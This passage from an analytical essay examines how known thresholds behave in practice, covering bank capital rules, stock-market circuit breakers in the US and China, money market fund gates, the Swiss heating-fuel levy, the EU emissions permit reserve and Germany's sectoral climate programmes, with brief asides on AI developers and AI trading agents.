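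Part of the package responds to SVB. According to a summary by RegAlert (2026), large regional banks would have to include most of the unrealised gains and losses they may now leave out of regulatory capital, with five years to adjust. This would have made only a modest difference at SVB, because it covers only bonds that a bank holds as available for sale. Counting SVB's losses on those bonds would have lowered its 12 percent ratio by less than two percentage points, leaving it well capitalised. The $15 billion in losses on bonds it meant to keep would still not have counted.

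The same summary lists a plan to adjust dollar thresholds for inflation. That would stop inflation alone from pushing banks over a threshold, but banks would still have a reason to stay just below it.

*Regulatory Capital Rules* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2026) would revise the risk weights. Lower weights can move a bank up a category without adding any capital. After losing $26 million, the invented bank had $58 million in capital against $774 million in risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 7.5 percent, and was undercapitalised. If new weights reduced those assets by 8 percent, to $712 million, the ratio would rise to 8.1 percent and the bank would become adequately capitalised. It would no longer have to give its regulator a recovery plan, although its loans would be no safer than before. The change would not affect the leverage ratio or the 2 percent closure threshold, which do not use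 risk weights.

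## Trading halts and money market fund gates

Market-wide trading halts stop all share trading after a steep fall in prices, and money market fund gates let a fund suspend withdrawals when its easily sold assets run low. Investors who fear a halt or a gate try to sell or withdraw first, which lowers prices or drains the fund and so brings the threshold closer. This anticipation effect largely determined how well both triggers worked. A bank that fears its capital thresholds, by contrast, can move away from them by raising more capital.

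### American trading halts since 1988

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that trading had broken down through chaos and system failure even without planned halts, and that halts planned in advance would be far better. The exchanges introduced such halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988. The table draws on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms.

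| Year | Falls that stopped trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | One hour; two hours |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Up to one hour; up to two hours or the rest of the day; the rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500, an index of 500 companies | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; the rest of the day |

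The early thresholds were set in points, so they became tighter as share prices rose. When the rule was first triggered, on 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.54 percent, and the Dow had fallen at least that far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. The Dow then dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day under a provision for late falls. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, found little evidence that sellers had been struggling to find buyers. Many in the industry suspected that the halt had added to the selling, because the next threshold was close and would end trading until the following morning.

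The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much wider. The new thresholds were too wide for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, but trading was not halted because the Dow had not fallen 10 percent.

The present thresholds are a compromise between the two, and are based on the percentage fall from the previous day's close. Falls of 7 and 13 percent can each halt trading only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m., while a 20 percent fall closes the market at any hour. A computer checks the index every second and sends the signal to halt, so nobody has to decide whether the market is in trouble.

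The 7 percent threshold fired four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Threshold crossed | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The trading halts worked. Trading stopped in all listed securities, of which there were more than 9,000, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The main weak point was the futures exchange in Chicago, where staff stopped trading manually after hearing about the halt on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the minute or so this took.

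### China's four-day rule

After a turbulent 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the pause, it fell from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes. On 7 January it triggered both halts again, and the trading day lasted 30 minutes. The commission suspended the rule that day.

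China had repeated the American design of 1997, with a closing threshold set soon after the first pause. After the pause, anyone who still wanted to sell could do so only until the market fell another two percentage points. Under the present American rule, the market must fall another 13 points after the first halt before it closes for the day. Chinese share prices also vary more from day to day, so a 5 percent fall is less unusual there. The S&P 500, by contrast, had fallen 7 percent below the previous day's close on only 16 days between 1962 and the working group's report.

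### Why a nearby halt makes traders sell sooner

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that sensible traders would sell ahead of a closure even in a market that otherwise works perfectly. In the paper's model, two groups of investors disagree about how well companies will do, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. This is reasonably safe while the market is open, because they can sell as soon as the news gets worse. Once it closes they cannot sell, and if bad news arrives they may be unable to repay their loans. The optimists in the model therefore sell shares to pay off all their debts before the market closes.

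To do so, they have to sell shares to the pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth. The price when the market closes therefore reflects the pessimists' opinion alone, even if they own only a small part of the market.

Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90, and that optimists own 80 percent of all wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two values, weighted by wealth:

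0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $90 = $98.

If a rule closes the market at $90, the optimists sell once closure is imminent, which pushes the price down to $90 and closes the market. Without the rule, the same news would have left the price at $98. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the price without the rule would have been $95, so the rule would have lowered it by $5 instead of $8. The rule therefore lowers the price more when pessimists own less of the market.

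Optimists who see this coming sell earlier, while the price is still some way above the threshold. Their selling pushes the price down further and makes it swing more, which makes a halt more likely. Traders call this the magnet effect. It is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price gets closer.

The effect can also mislead regulators when they choose a threshold. If they base it on how often the market fell 5 percent in the years before they had a circuit breaker, they will underestimate how often the rule will halt trading, because nobody was selling to avoid a halt in those years.

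In the model, a closed market stays closed until the end of the trading period, so the model fits the Chinese 7 percent step or the American 20 percent step better than it fits a 15-minute pause. The 2017 version also assumes that all trading is useful, so closing the market can only do harm. A later version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), drops that assumption. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is sensible risk sharing and how much is irrational speculation.

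### Is the magnet effect real?

Large halts are rare, so the researchers looked for the effect on days without one. Vereckey summarises their test for MIT's business school in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The researchers used trades between 2013 and 2020 in a futures contract that closely follows the S&P 500 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market got closer to a threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The swings also grew faster the closer the market got.

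All this matches the theory, but when a market has fallen 5 or 6 percent, alarming news has usually come first, and that alone increases trading and volatility. The acceleration close to the threshold is better evidence for a magnet effect, though panic can accelerate without one.

The evidence from March 2020 suggests that halt thresholds do not strongly attract prices. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell as much as 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, studied second-by-second trading and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

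Both groups represent exchanges, which designed and run the system. The four halts are a small sample, and three of them came within six minutes of the opening bell, after futures had fallen by their 5 percent limit overnight. On 16 March the market was open for one second before the halt. Prices slid toward the threshold during the day only on 18 March, over about two hours. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold in March 2020. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market then stayed near 7 percent down for most of the session.

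Single shares in China also have daily price limits, and the evidence on these is no clearer. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier research on such limits as contradictory.

A 15-minute pause probably causes little early selling. A threshold that closes the market for the day is more dangerous in theory, and the events in China are consistent with this, although nobody can know how far prices would have fallen there without the rule. The American 20 percent threshold has never been triggered, and the working group declined to say whether a magnet effect exists near it.

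The benefit of the March 2020 pauses is also uncertain. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more and trading became more expensive immediately after the market reopened, but that the halts brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. It concludes that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

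In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) found that suspending a single share may not improve trading in that share but does help stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares in a falling market.

Chen would rather have regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading than rely on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that a trigger based on how much prices swing would weaken the magnet effect. Either change would make the rule less simple. Everyone can see that an index has fallen 7 percent, but somebody would have to judge within minutes whether trading is disorderly, under pressure from people with money at stake.

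### The 30 percent rule for money market funds

Money market funds collect cash from companies and households, invest it in short-term debt and let investors withdraw it any day. American funds held $4.3 trillion at the end of 2019, according to *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2022), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Prime funds, which lend mainly to banks and companies, held 28 percent of that. Their investments are safe in normal times but hard to sell in a crisis.

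In September 2008 one prime fund lost money on the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, and frightened investors pulled money out of the others. The SEC responded with two sets of reforms. The second, adopted in 2014 and in force from October 2016, let prime funds slow withdrawals when their weekly liquid assets ran low. These assets were cash, government securities and anything else that would turn into cash within a week. If they fell below 30 percent of its total assets, a fund could charge investors up to 2 percent to withdraw, or impose a "gate", which suspended withdrawals for up to ten business days.

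Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, argued that the reform would reduce the risk of runs. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to withdraw their money before a gate closed, and that a run on one fund could spread to others whose investors feared the same treatment. Two of the five commissioners voted against the reform.

A fund can reach the 30 percent threshold while it still has plenty of cash. Suppose a fund has $10 billion in assets, of which $4 billion is liquid, and meets all withdrawals from its liquid assets. After withdrawals of $1.43 billion, it has $2.57 billion in liquid assets out of $8.57 billion, or about 30 percent. It could still pay out more than it has paid so far, but its investors now face a possible fee or gate.

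An investor has little reason to wait. If a prime fund pays 0.2 percent a year more than a fund that holds only government debt, staying another week earns the investor about 0.004 percent extra. If the fund might charge 2 percent to withdraw, leaving is better once the chance of a fee within the week exceeds about 1 in 500. A company that needs the money for wages may leave even sooner, because a gate could stop it from paying its staff.

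### The run of March 2020

Between 9 and 20 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion, about 30 percent of total assets, from institutional prime funds, which serve companies and other large investors. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four Federal Reserve economists, examines whether the rule made the withdrawals worse.

They compared each fund's daily flow of money during those two weeks with its flow in the preceding month. In simplified form, their equation is

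flow = a × crisis + b × liquid share + c × (crisis × liquid share) + other factors,

where "crisis" is 1 during the run and 0 before it. The number that matters is c, which measures how much more investors cared about the liquid share during the run. In the month before, they hardly reacted to it. During the run c was about 0.14, so a fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower, a typical difference between funds, lost about 0.9 percent more of its assets each day. Average daily outflows were about three times that. A version of the equation that allowed the effect to vary showed that it was strongest in funds below 40 percent, which were closest to the threshold.

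Investors may have preferred funds with more cash whether or not a rule existed, which would explain this pattern. The economists tested this in several ways.

- Funds also published their daily liquid assets, the share they could turn into cash within a day. Investors worried about cash should have cared at least as much about that figure. It had no detectable effect, and it was not tied to fees or gates.
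- In the run of 2008, before the rule existed, c was only 0.02, and withdrawals did not accelerate as funds approached 30 percent.
- Some funds happened to hold more debt that was due for repayment during the crisis, which raised their liquid share for reasons unrelated to what investors were doing. A higher liquid share from this source also reduced withdrawals.

The result also held after allowing for changes in the value of the funds' shares and for how risky their investments were.

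The test using the daily figure is the most persuasive, because investors could see both numbers every day and reacted only to the one that had consequences. The comparison with 2008 is weaker. Funds did not have to publish daily figures then, so investors could hardly have reacted to them, and the economists had to estimate the liquid share from weekly data.

The comparison also casts doubt on the stronger claim that the rule made the run larger. In 2008, institutional prime funds also lost about 30 percent of their assets in roughly two weeks, without any gates. The study shows convincingly that the threshold affected which funds lost assets fastest. It is harder to say how much smaller the whole run would have been without the threshold, and Li and colleagues sometimes write only that the rule "might have exacerbated" the run.

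No fund imposed a gate or charged a fee in March 2020, so the rule's effects that month came entirely from fear that funds would. Only one fund, run by Northern Trust, fell below the 30 percent threshold, and it chose not to use either measure. Its investors kept leaving, and in July it decided to close down.

The companies that ran the funds spent heavily to avoid crossing the threshold. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that Goldman Sachs bought about $1.8 billion of assets from two of its own funds to keep them above 30 percent, and that Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its funds for the same reason.

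On 23 March the Federal Reserve opened a facility that lent banks money to buy assets from the funds. Because the funds could now get cash this way, investors no longer had to worry that the next withdrawal would push a fund below the threshold. The funds sold about $53 billion of assets through the facility in its first seven business days, and the daily flows of institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points. Similar dollar funds based abroad, which could not use the facility, recovered more slowly.

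### The repeal of 2023

In July 2023 the SEC removed the link between a money market fund's level of liquid assets and restrictions on withdrawals. Funds can no longer impose a gate, which suspends withdrawals, unless they are permanently closing. They must now hold at least 50 percent of their assets in weekly liquid assets, up from 30 percent, but falling below the minimum no longer exposes investors to a fee.

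The SEC kept fees. Institutional prime funds must charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is negligible. The fee depends on what it would cost the fund to sell assets to meet the withdrawals.

This trigger also has a known threshold, but it gives investors less reason to rush. Under the old rule, investors who left early paid nothing, while those who stayed risked being unable to withdraw. The new rule charges investors who leave on a day of heavy withdrawals for the cost they cause, which protects the others from bearing it. Investors also cannot watch the indicator approach the threshold over several days, because the count restarts each morning. Some incentive to rush remains, since someone who expects heavy withdrawals tomorrow can still avoid the fee by leaving today.

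### When a known threshold calms and when it causes a rush

A known threshold tends to cause a rush when acting early brings it closer and waiting is much worse than leaving. Money fund gates met both conditions, because each withdrawal lowered the fund's liquid share, and a gate could lock up a company's cash for two weeks while moving to a government fund cost almost nothing. The American trading halt, triggered when the index falls 7 percent, meets only the first condition. Selling lowers the index, but few people will accept a bad price to avoid a 15-minute wait.

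How far the threshold is from everyday conditions also matters. A trigger that ordinary bad news can reach keeps people on guard, as in China, whereas most American investors can ignore a 7 percent threshold on almost every trading day. The distance to the next threshold matters too. The pauses of 1997 and 2016 gave traders time to think, but traders also had to consider that the market might soon close until the next day.

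Under the right conditions, a halt can also stop a rush that would have happened anyway. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares spirals of falling share prices to bank runs such as the one on Silicon Valley Bank. People may sell only because they expect others to sell, and a pause gives buyers time to notice that prices are low. This works best when the pause is short and applies to everyone at once. Investors could avoid a fund gate by moving to another fund, so those who feared a gate had a reason to leave first.

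Giving managers discretion did not help the funds either. Managers could choose whether to impose a gate, and the one fund that could have imposed one declined, but investors withdrew their money without waiting to see what their own managers would do. A waiver reassures people only if they are confident that someone will use it. The same incentives could lead AI developers to hurry their work if they expected that crossing a known threshold would trigger a long pause.

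Regulators are already considering halts for markets in which AI systems do the trading. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents might all react to the same event in the same way, and raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" in case faulty models cause a meltdown. If those agents also learn to anticipate the halt in the same way, they could all try to sell before it.

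## Climate rules that adjust automatically: Switzerland, the EU and Germany

A trading halt takes effect within seconds, but these three climate rules take a year or more. Switzerland raised a levy on heating fuels when emissions missed a target. The European Union cuts the supply of emission permits when too many are in circulation. In Germany, a ministry whose sector emitted too much had to write an emergency programme to correct the excess. The Swiss and EU measures took effect on schedule, but the German cabinet failed to adopt the programmes the law required for transport and buildings, and in 2024 parliament loosened the law.

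### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

Switzerland has a levy on heating oil, gas and coal based on the carbon dioxide (CO2) they release. Under the first trigger, the levy would begin in January 2008 unless emissions from these fuels in 2006 were at least 6 percent below their 1990 level. They were only 4.6 percent below it, according to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007), so the levy began at 12 francs per tonne of CO2.

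The rate rose to 36 francs in 2010. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2012) sets out the later steps. All percentages in the table are shares of 1990 emissions.

| Start | Year tested | Rule | Emissions | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2006 | 12 francs if above 94% | 95.4% | 12 francs |
| 2014 | 2012 | 60 francs if above 79% | Above 79% | 60 francs |
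| 2016 | 2014 | 72 francs if above 76%, 84 if above 78% | 78.6% | 84 francs |
| 2018 | 2016 | 96 francs if above 73%, 120 if above 76% | Between 73% and 76% | 96 francs |
| 2022 | 2020 | 120 francs if above 67% | 69% | 120 francs |

The 2014 figure comes from Le News' *Big rises in Swiss carbon tax from 1 January 2016* (2015), which reports a fall from 23.4 to 18.4 million tonnes. Emissions were only 0.6 percentage points above the upper threshold, but this made the levy 84 francs instead of 72. Heating also depends on the weather, so the government publishes a second set of figures corrected for mild and cold winters.

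Each increase was small for a household. Burning a litre of heating oil releases 2.65 kilograms of CO2, so a house that uses 2,000 litres a year paid about 127 francs more after the levy rose from 96 to 120 francs per tonne. The government returns most of the revenue to residents and businesses, however much energy they use, so a household with low emissions can get back more than it pays. That made the response easier to tolerate than sanctions that threatened American farmers' wheat sales, for example.

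The levy was less automatic in law than in practice. Under the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2011), the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, "may" raise the rate to at most 120 francs if emissions miss an interim target. The Council turned this power into a schedule by writing the steps into its own ordinance, which the Federal Office for the Environment says gave households and businesses some certainty for planning and investment. But the Council can amend an ordinance without a vote in parliament. It added the 2022 step, which depended on 2020 emissions, on 25 November 2020, so nobody had much time left to cut that year's emissions in anticipation.

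Emissions from heating fuels fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2020. The levy probably contributed, but building standards and better boilers would have reduced emissions anyway, and we can't tell from the sequence of rates how much each contributed. The schedule guaranteed a higher price but no particular cut in emissions. Owners replace their heating systems perhaps once every 20 years, so a price rise takes years to have its full effect, and emissions were above the next target in every round in the table.

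In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a new CO2 Act that would have raised the ceiling on the levy from 120 to 210 francs. The law also included a charge on air tickets and allowed higher costs for motor fuel, so the vote was about more than the levy. A few weeks later the government published the 2020 emissions, and the existing rule, which the referendum had left in force, raised the levy to its maximum of 120 francs (Swissinfo, 2021).

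The levy was still 120 francs in 2026, according to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy*, and it cannot rise further under current law, according to the office's page *CO2 statistics*. Once a levy reaches a fixed maximum, the trigger can no longer raise it, even if emissions are still too high.

### The EU's reserve of emission permits

In the EU's carbon market, companies such as power producers, manufacturers, airlines and shipping lines must hand in one permit for each tonne they emit. Governments auction some permits and give others away. After the 2008 financial crisis, a large surplus made permits cheap, so companies had little reason to cut emissions. In 2015 the EU agreed on the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019 and takes permits off the market by formula.

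Each year the European Commission calculates how many permits companies and traders still hold. Its *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the current rules.

| Permits in circulation | What happens over the following September to August |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve takes 24% of the number in circulation out of planned auctions |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes everything above 833 million |
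| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million for auction |

For the end of 2025, the Commission added the permits left over from before 2013 to those that governments had since issued and certain international credits, and subtracted emissions and voluntary cancellations:

20,592,877,431 − 19,569,383,229 = 1,023,494,202 permits in circulation.

This was in the middle band, so the reserve takes the excess over 833 million:

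1,023,494,202 − 833,000,000 = 190,494,202 permits.

The year before, 1,148,049,585 permits had been in circulation. That was above the upper threshold, so the 24 percent rate applied, which came to 275,531,900 permits. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the surplus had now fallen below a key threshold for the first time.

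The calculation requires accurate data but no judgement about whether the market is healthy. Its result is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a small reporting error can change what the reserve does. If companies had under-reported their emissions since 2013 by 1 percent, the true number of allowances in circulation would be about 828 million, and the reserve should take none.

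The middle band was added in 2023. Before then, the full 24 percent rate applied once the number of permits in circulation passed 833 million. At 832 million, no permits would have gone into the reserve, but at 834 million, about 200 million would have. So a tiny change in the published figure could matter a great deal to traders. The amendment removed that jump. The intake now rises gradually from zero at 833 million permits to 263 million at 1,096 million, which is almost exactly what the 24 percent rate gives at that point.

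### Cancelled permits and the price

Taking permits off the market raises the price much less if they will come back later. A company that plans ahead can use more of its own stock now and buy the returning permits in ten years. In 2018 the EU therefore doubled the rate at which the reserve took in permits, from 12 to 24 percent until 2023, and decided that from 2023 permits in the reserve above a limit would become invalid. The limit was at first the previous year's auction volume. The 2023 amendments fixed it at 400 million permits and kept the 24 percent rate until 2030.

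By the end of 2024 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion permits, according to *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. That equals about two years of the emissions the market covers, at the average rate since 2013.

A permit cost well under €10 when the EU agreed to create the reserve (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). The price roughly tripled during 2018, before the reserve had taken in any permits. Anticipation is a plausible explanation, since traders had just learned that a reform would shrink the surplus faster and permanently remove much of it. But the same reform made the overall limit on emissions fall faster from 2021, so the timing cannot show how much of the rise came from the reserve.

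Economists have also criticised the cancellation rule for rewarding some climate policies and undermining others, depending on when people learn of them. If a coal plant closes today while the surplus is large, its unused permits stay in circulation. The reserve then takes in more permits, which the EU eventually cancels, so the closure permanently reduces total emissions.

Announcing the closure years ahead can have the opposite effect. In a hypothetical example, a government announces that coal plants will close in 2035, which will free 100 million permits. Traders expect permits to be cheaper after 2035, so they sell some now, and the price falls. Other companies then emit 30 million tonnes more before 2035 than they had planned, which leaves 30 million fewer permits in circulation. In the middle band, the reserve then takes in 30 million fewer permits, so the EU cancels 30 million fewer.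 If the surplus has gone by 2035, the 100 million permits from the coal plants are not cancelled, and other companies use them. The closure has then raised total emissions by 30 million tonnes.

The size of this effect depends on how far ahead traders look and how long the surplus lasts, and the example assumes a strong reaction. Still, its direction is awkward for governments, which usually announce closures early so that workers and companies can prepare.

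### The changes of 2026

High energy prices made the cancellations a political problem. On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop them, arguing that the EU might need a larger stock of permits when supply tightens in later decades. Governments and members of the European Parliament then took different positions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) and *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*.

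| Position | Cancellation of permits in the reserve |
|---|---|
| Existing rule | Everything above 400 million |
| Commission, April | None |
| Governments, September | None until the end of 2030, then everything above 800 million |
| Parliament, September | Everything above 650 million from February 2027 |
| Provisional deal, 20 October | Everything above 700 million, as soon as the change takes effect |

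The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. The governments still had to formally adopt it.

The existing default put the negotiators under time pressure. The reserve held 400 million permits on 1 January 2026, and the official figures imply that it will take in about 247 million more by year-end. In January 2027 the EU would cancel all 247 million under the old limit but none under the new one, since the total of 647 million is below 700 million. In June a senior Commission official had urged the Parliament to act quickly to prevent the cancellation, according to Carbon Pulse's *Senior EU Commission official urges Parliament to swiftly adopt ETS market stability* (2026). The Parliament's opening position set a start date in February, which would have been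 a month too late.

Raising a threshold just before it takes effect comes close to a waiver, even though the EU did it by ordinary legislation. But the default gave supporters of cancellation some bargaining power, because the permits would have been cancelled if the talks had failed. The final deal kept a mechanism that the Commission had wanted to end.

A wider proposal that followed in July would halve the intake rate to 12 percent and make the reserve's parameters decline each year (van Thuyne, *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System*, 2026). With 1,148 million permits in circulation, the reserve would take in 138 million instead of 276 million. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, warns of chronic oversupply in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026). It based that warning partly on the assumption that cancellation would end, which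 the October deal avoided. The slower intake remains a fair concern if emissions fall faster than the Commission expects, but the rate will matter much less if the surplus keeps shrinking as it did in 2025.

The EU is also preparing a second carbon market, for road transport and buildings, which will start in 2028 with its own reserve. The Commission proposed changes to that reserve on 27 November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve* (2026). A text from the Council of the EU would keep unreleased permits valid after 2030. It would also release permits more gradually, in proportion to the shortfall, once fewer than 260 million are in circulation. This moves from a single large response toward a graded one, as in the first market.

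### Germany's emergency programmes

Germany's 2019 climate law set a yearly emissions limit for each sector of the economy, such as transport, buildings and industry, and made one or more ministries responsible for each. *Klageschrift Klimaschutz* (2023), a lawsuit against the government, describes a strict timetable. The environment agency published the previous year's emissions on 15 March. An independent panel of five experts, the Expertenrat für Klimafragen, reviewed the figures within a month. If a sector had exceeded its limit, the responsible ministry had three more months to present an emergency programme to bring the sector back within its limits in the following years. The cabinet then had to decide on the measures.

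The figures below are in millions of tonnes. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from a court judgment, Oberverwaltungsgericht Berlin-Brandenburg's *Klage eines anerkannten Naturschutzverbandes gegen das Unterlassen eines Beschlusses über ein Sofortprogramm* (2023), and the 2023 figures come from ecomento's *Expertenrat für Klimafragen bestätigt erneute Zielverfehlung für Verkehr* (2024).

| Sector and year | Emissions | Limit | Excess |
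|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, 2021 | 115.5 | 113 | 2.5 |
| Buildings, 2022 | 112 | 108 | 4 |
| Transport, 2021 | 148 | 145 | 3 |
| Transport, 2022 | 148 | 139 | 9 |
| Transport, 2023 | 146 | 133 | 13 |

Transport emissions hardly changed while the limit fell, so the excess quadrupled in two years. The agency later revised the 2021 figure for buildings up to 118 million tonnes, which doubled that sector's excess. The experts confirmed every miss in the table, and the dispute was about how to respond.

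Both sets of ministries presented programmes on time, in July 2022. The transport ministry, led by Volker Wissing of the pro-business Free Democrats, promised to save about 13 million tonnes by 2030. It argued that this more than made up for the 3.1 million tonnes of excess in 2021. But the law also required the sector to stay within its limits in later years. The Expertenrat für Klimafragen's *Sofortprogramme können Einhaltung der Klimaziele nicht sicherstellen* (2022) calculated that transport would still exceed those limits by a total of 261 million tonnes by 2030. It used a figure of 14 million tonnes for the savings, about 5 percent of what was needed. The experts did not examine the ministry's assumptions in depth at that stage, because the ministry had pointed to a much broader government programme due soon.

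The programme for buildings was much more serious, with claimed savings of 137 million tonnes. The sector would exceed its limits until 2027, but larger cuts from 2028 would offset the excess by 2030. The experts accepted that this could satisfy the law on a generous reading. They expected the programme to save a substantial amount but doubted that it would achieve the full savings. They also warned that leaving the larger cuts until the end of the decade increased the risk of missing the target.

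The word "following" could therefore mean at least two things. A ministry might have to meet every yearly limit from the next year on, or only the total up to 2030. The experts saw room for interpretation, as the German parliament's research service noted in a paper, and they asked the government to clarify the law before the next round.

In October 2023 the cabinet adopted a general climate programme for the whole economy, rather than adopting either programme as an emergency programme. It said the general programme would close about 900 million tonnes of a gap of more than 1,100 million by 2030. The experts had reviewed the parts for transport and buildings in August and found the transport measures far from sufficient. They judged that the buildings measures, which were meant to achieve less than the 2022 programme, did not meet the law's conditions either.

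Two environmental groups, Deutsche Umwelthilfe and BUND, sued. Clean Energy Wire's *Court ruling requires German govt to present climate action programmes* reports that the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg ruled against the government on 30 November 2023. The court ordered the cabinet to adopt a programme to keep both sectors within their limits from 2024 to 2030. The government had to act as quickly as possible, so that a sector could return to its path in the calendar year after the miss was established.

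The court still left the government wide freedom to choose the measures. It would check only whether the forecasts behind them were methodically sound, realistic and well explained, and whether the government had properly considered the experts' findings. It could order the government to produce an adequate plan but not write the plan itself. It also allowed an appeal.

The government continued to deny any breach. In a reply published by the Bundestag, it argued that its general programme already contained the required measures and that it had no legal duty to make a separate decision. According to an opposition question in the Bundestag's *Gerichtsverfahren gegen die Bundesregierung zum Klimaschutz*, the court had rejected this argument because the programme checked only whether the economy as a whole would meet its targets over several years.

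### The looser test of 2024

The cabinet had already approved a bill to amend the law in September 2023, two months before it lost in court. In April 2024 the experts confirmed that the transport sector had missed its target for the third time in a row, which would have required another emergency programme by July. Parliament passed the amendment later that month. Science Media Center's *Klimaschutz im Verkehr* (2024), a press briefing from the week before the vote, explains that the amendment would free the transport minister from having to present such a programme.

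A single miss in one sector was enough to trigger the old rule. Under the new rule, the government must act only if projections show, two years in a row, that combined emissions from all sectors between 2021 and 2030 will exceed the total allowed. Every ministry responsible for a sector then contributes to the response.

The reform lets Germany cut emissions where that costs least, which makes sense because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whether it comes from a car or a power station. It also uses projections, which can show a problem before it occurs, while last year's emissions show it only afterwards. But a projection depends on assumptions about growth, fuel prices and future policy, so it is much easier to dispute than measured emissions. Waiting for a second bad projection also adds a year to the response time. And with a single total, a fall in industrial output can hide a lack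 of progress in transport, where cars bought today will still be on the road in the late 2030s.

The experts still check the government's forecasts. When the cabinet approved a new climate programme in 2026, the experts expected Germany to narrowly miss its 2030 target and saw signs that the government had greatly overstated the programme's effects, according to Pomrehn's article *Regierung stellt Klimaschutzprogramm vor* in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt.

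### A formula or a duty to write a plan

Germany had the clearest timetable of the three and the closest independent scrutiny, but its rule was weaker because the government still had to decide how to respond after emissions crossed the threshold. Swiss and EU lawmakers had decided the response years earlier, and it went ahead if ministers did nothing. Swiss officials only had to charge the new rate in the ordinance, and EU officials had to subtract a published number of allowances from the auction calendar.

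A German emergency programme needed new policies, money and the agreement of a three-party coalition after a target had already been missed, and no measures took effect unless ministers acted. The ministry whose policies had failed also had to design the new measures, and tougher rules for drivers would have been unpopular with the minister's own supporters. It therefore had good reason to interpret its duty narrowly. National pledges under the Paris Agreement leave each government a similar choice, and AI developers face a comparable conflict of interest when they revise their own safety commitments.

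Compliance was also harder to check in Germany than in Switzerland. Anyone can see whether the Swiss levy is 96 or 120 francs, but judging whether a programme will keep transport emissions within their limits until 2030 requires a forecast, which even an honest ministry can get wrong.

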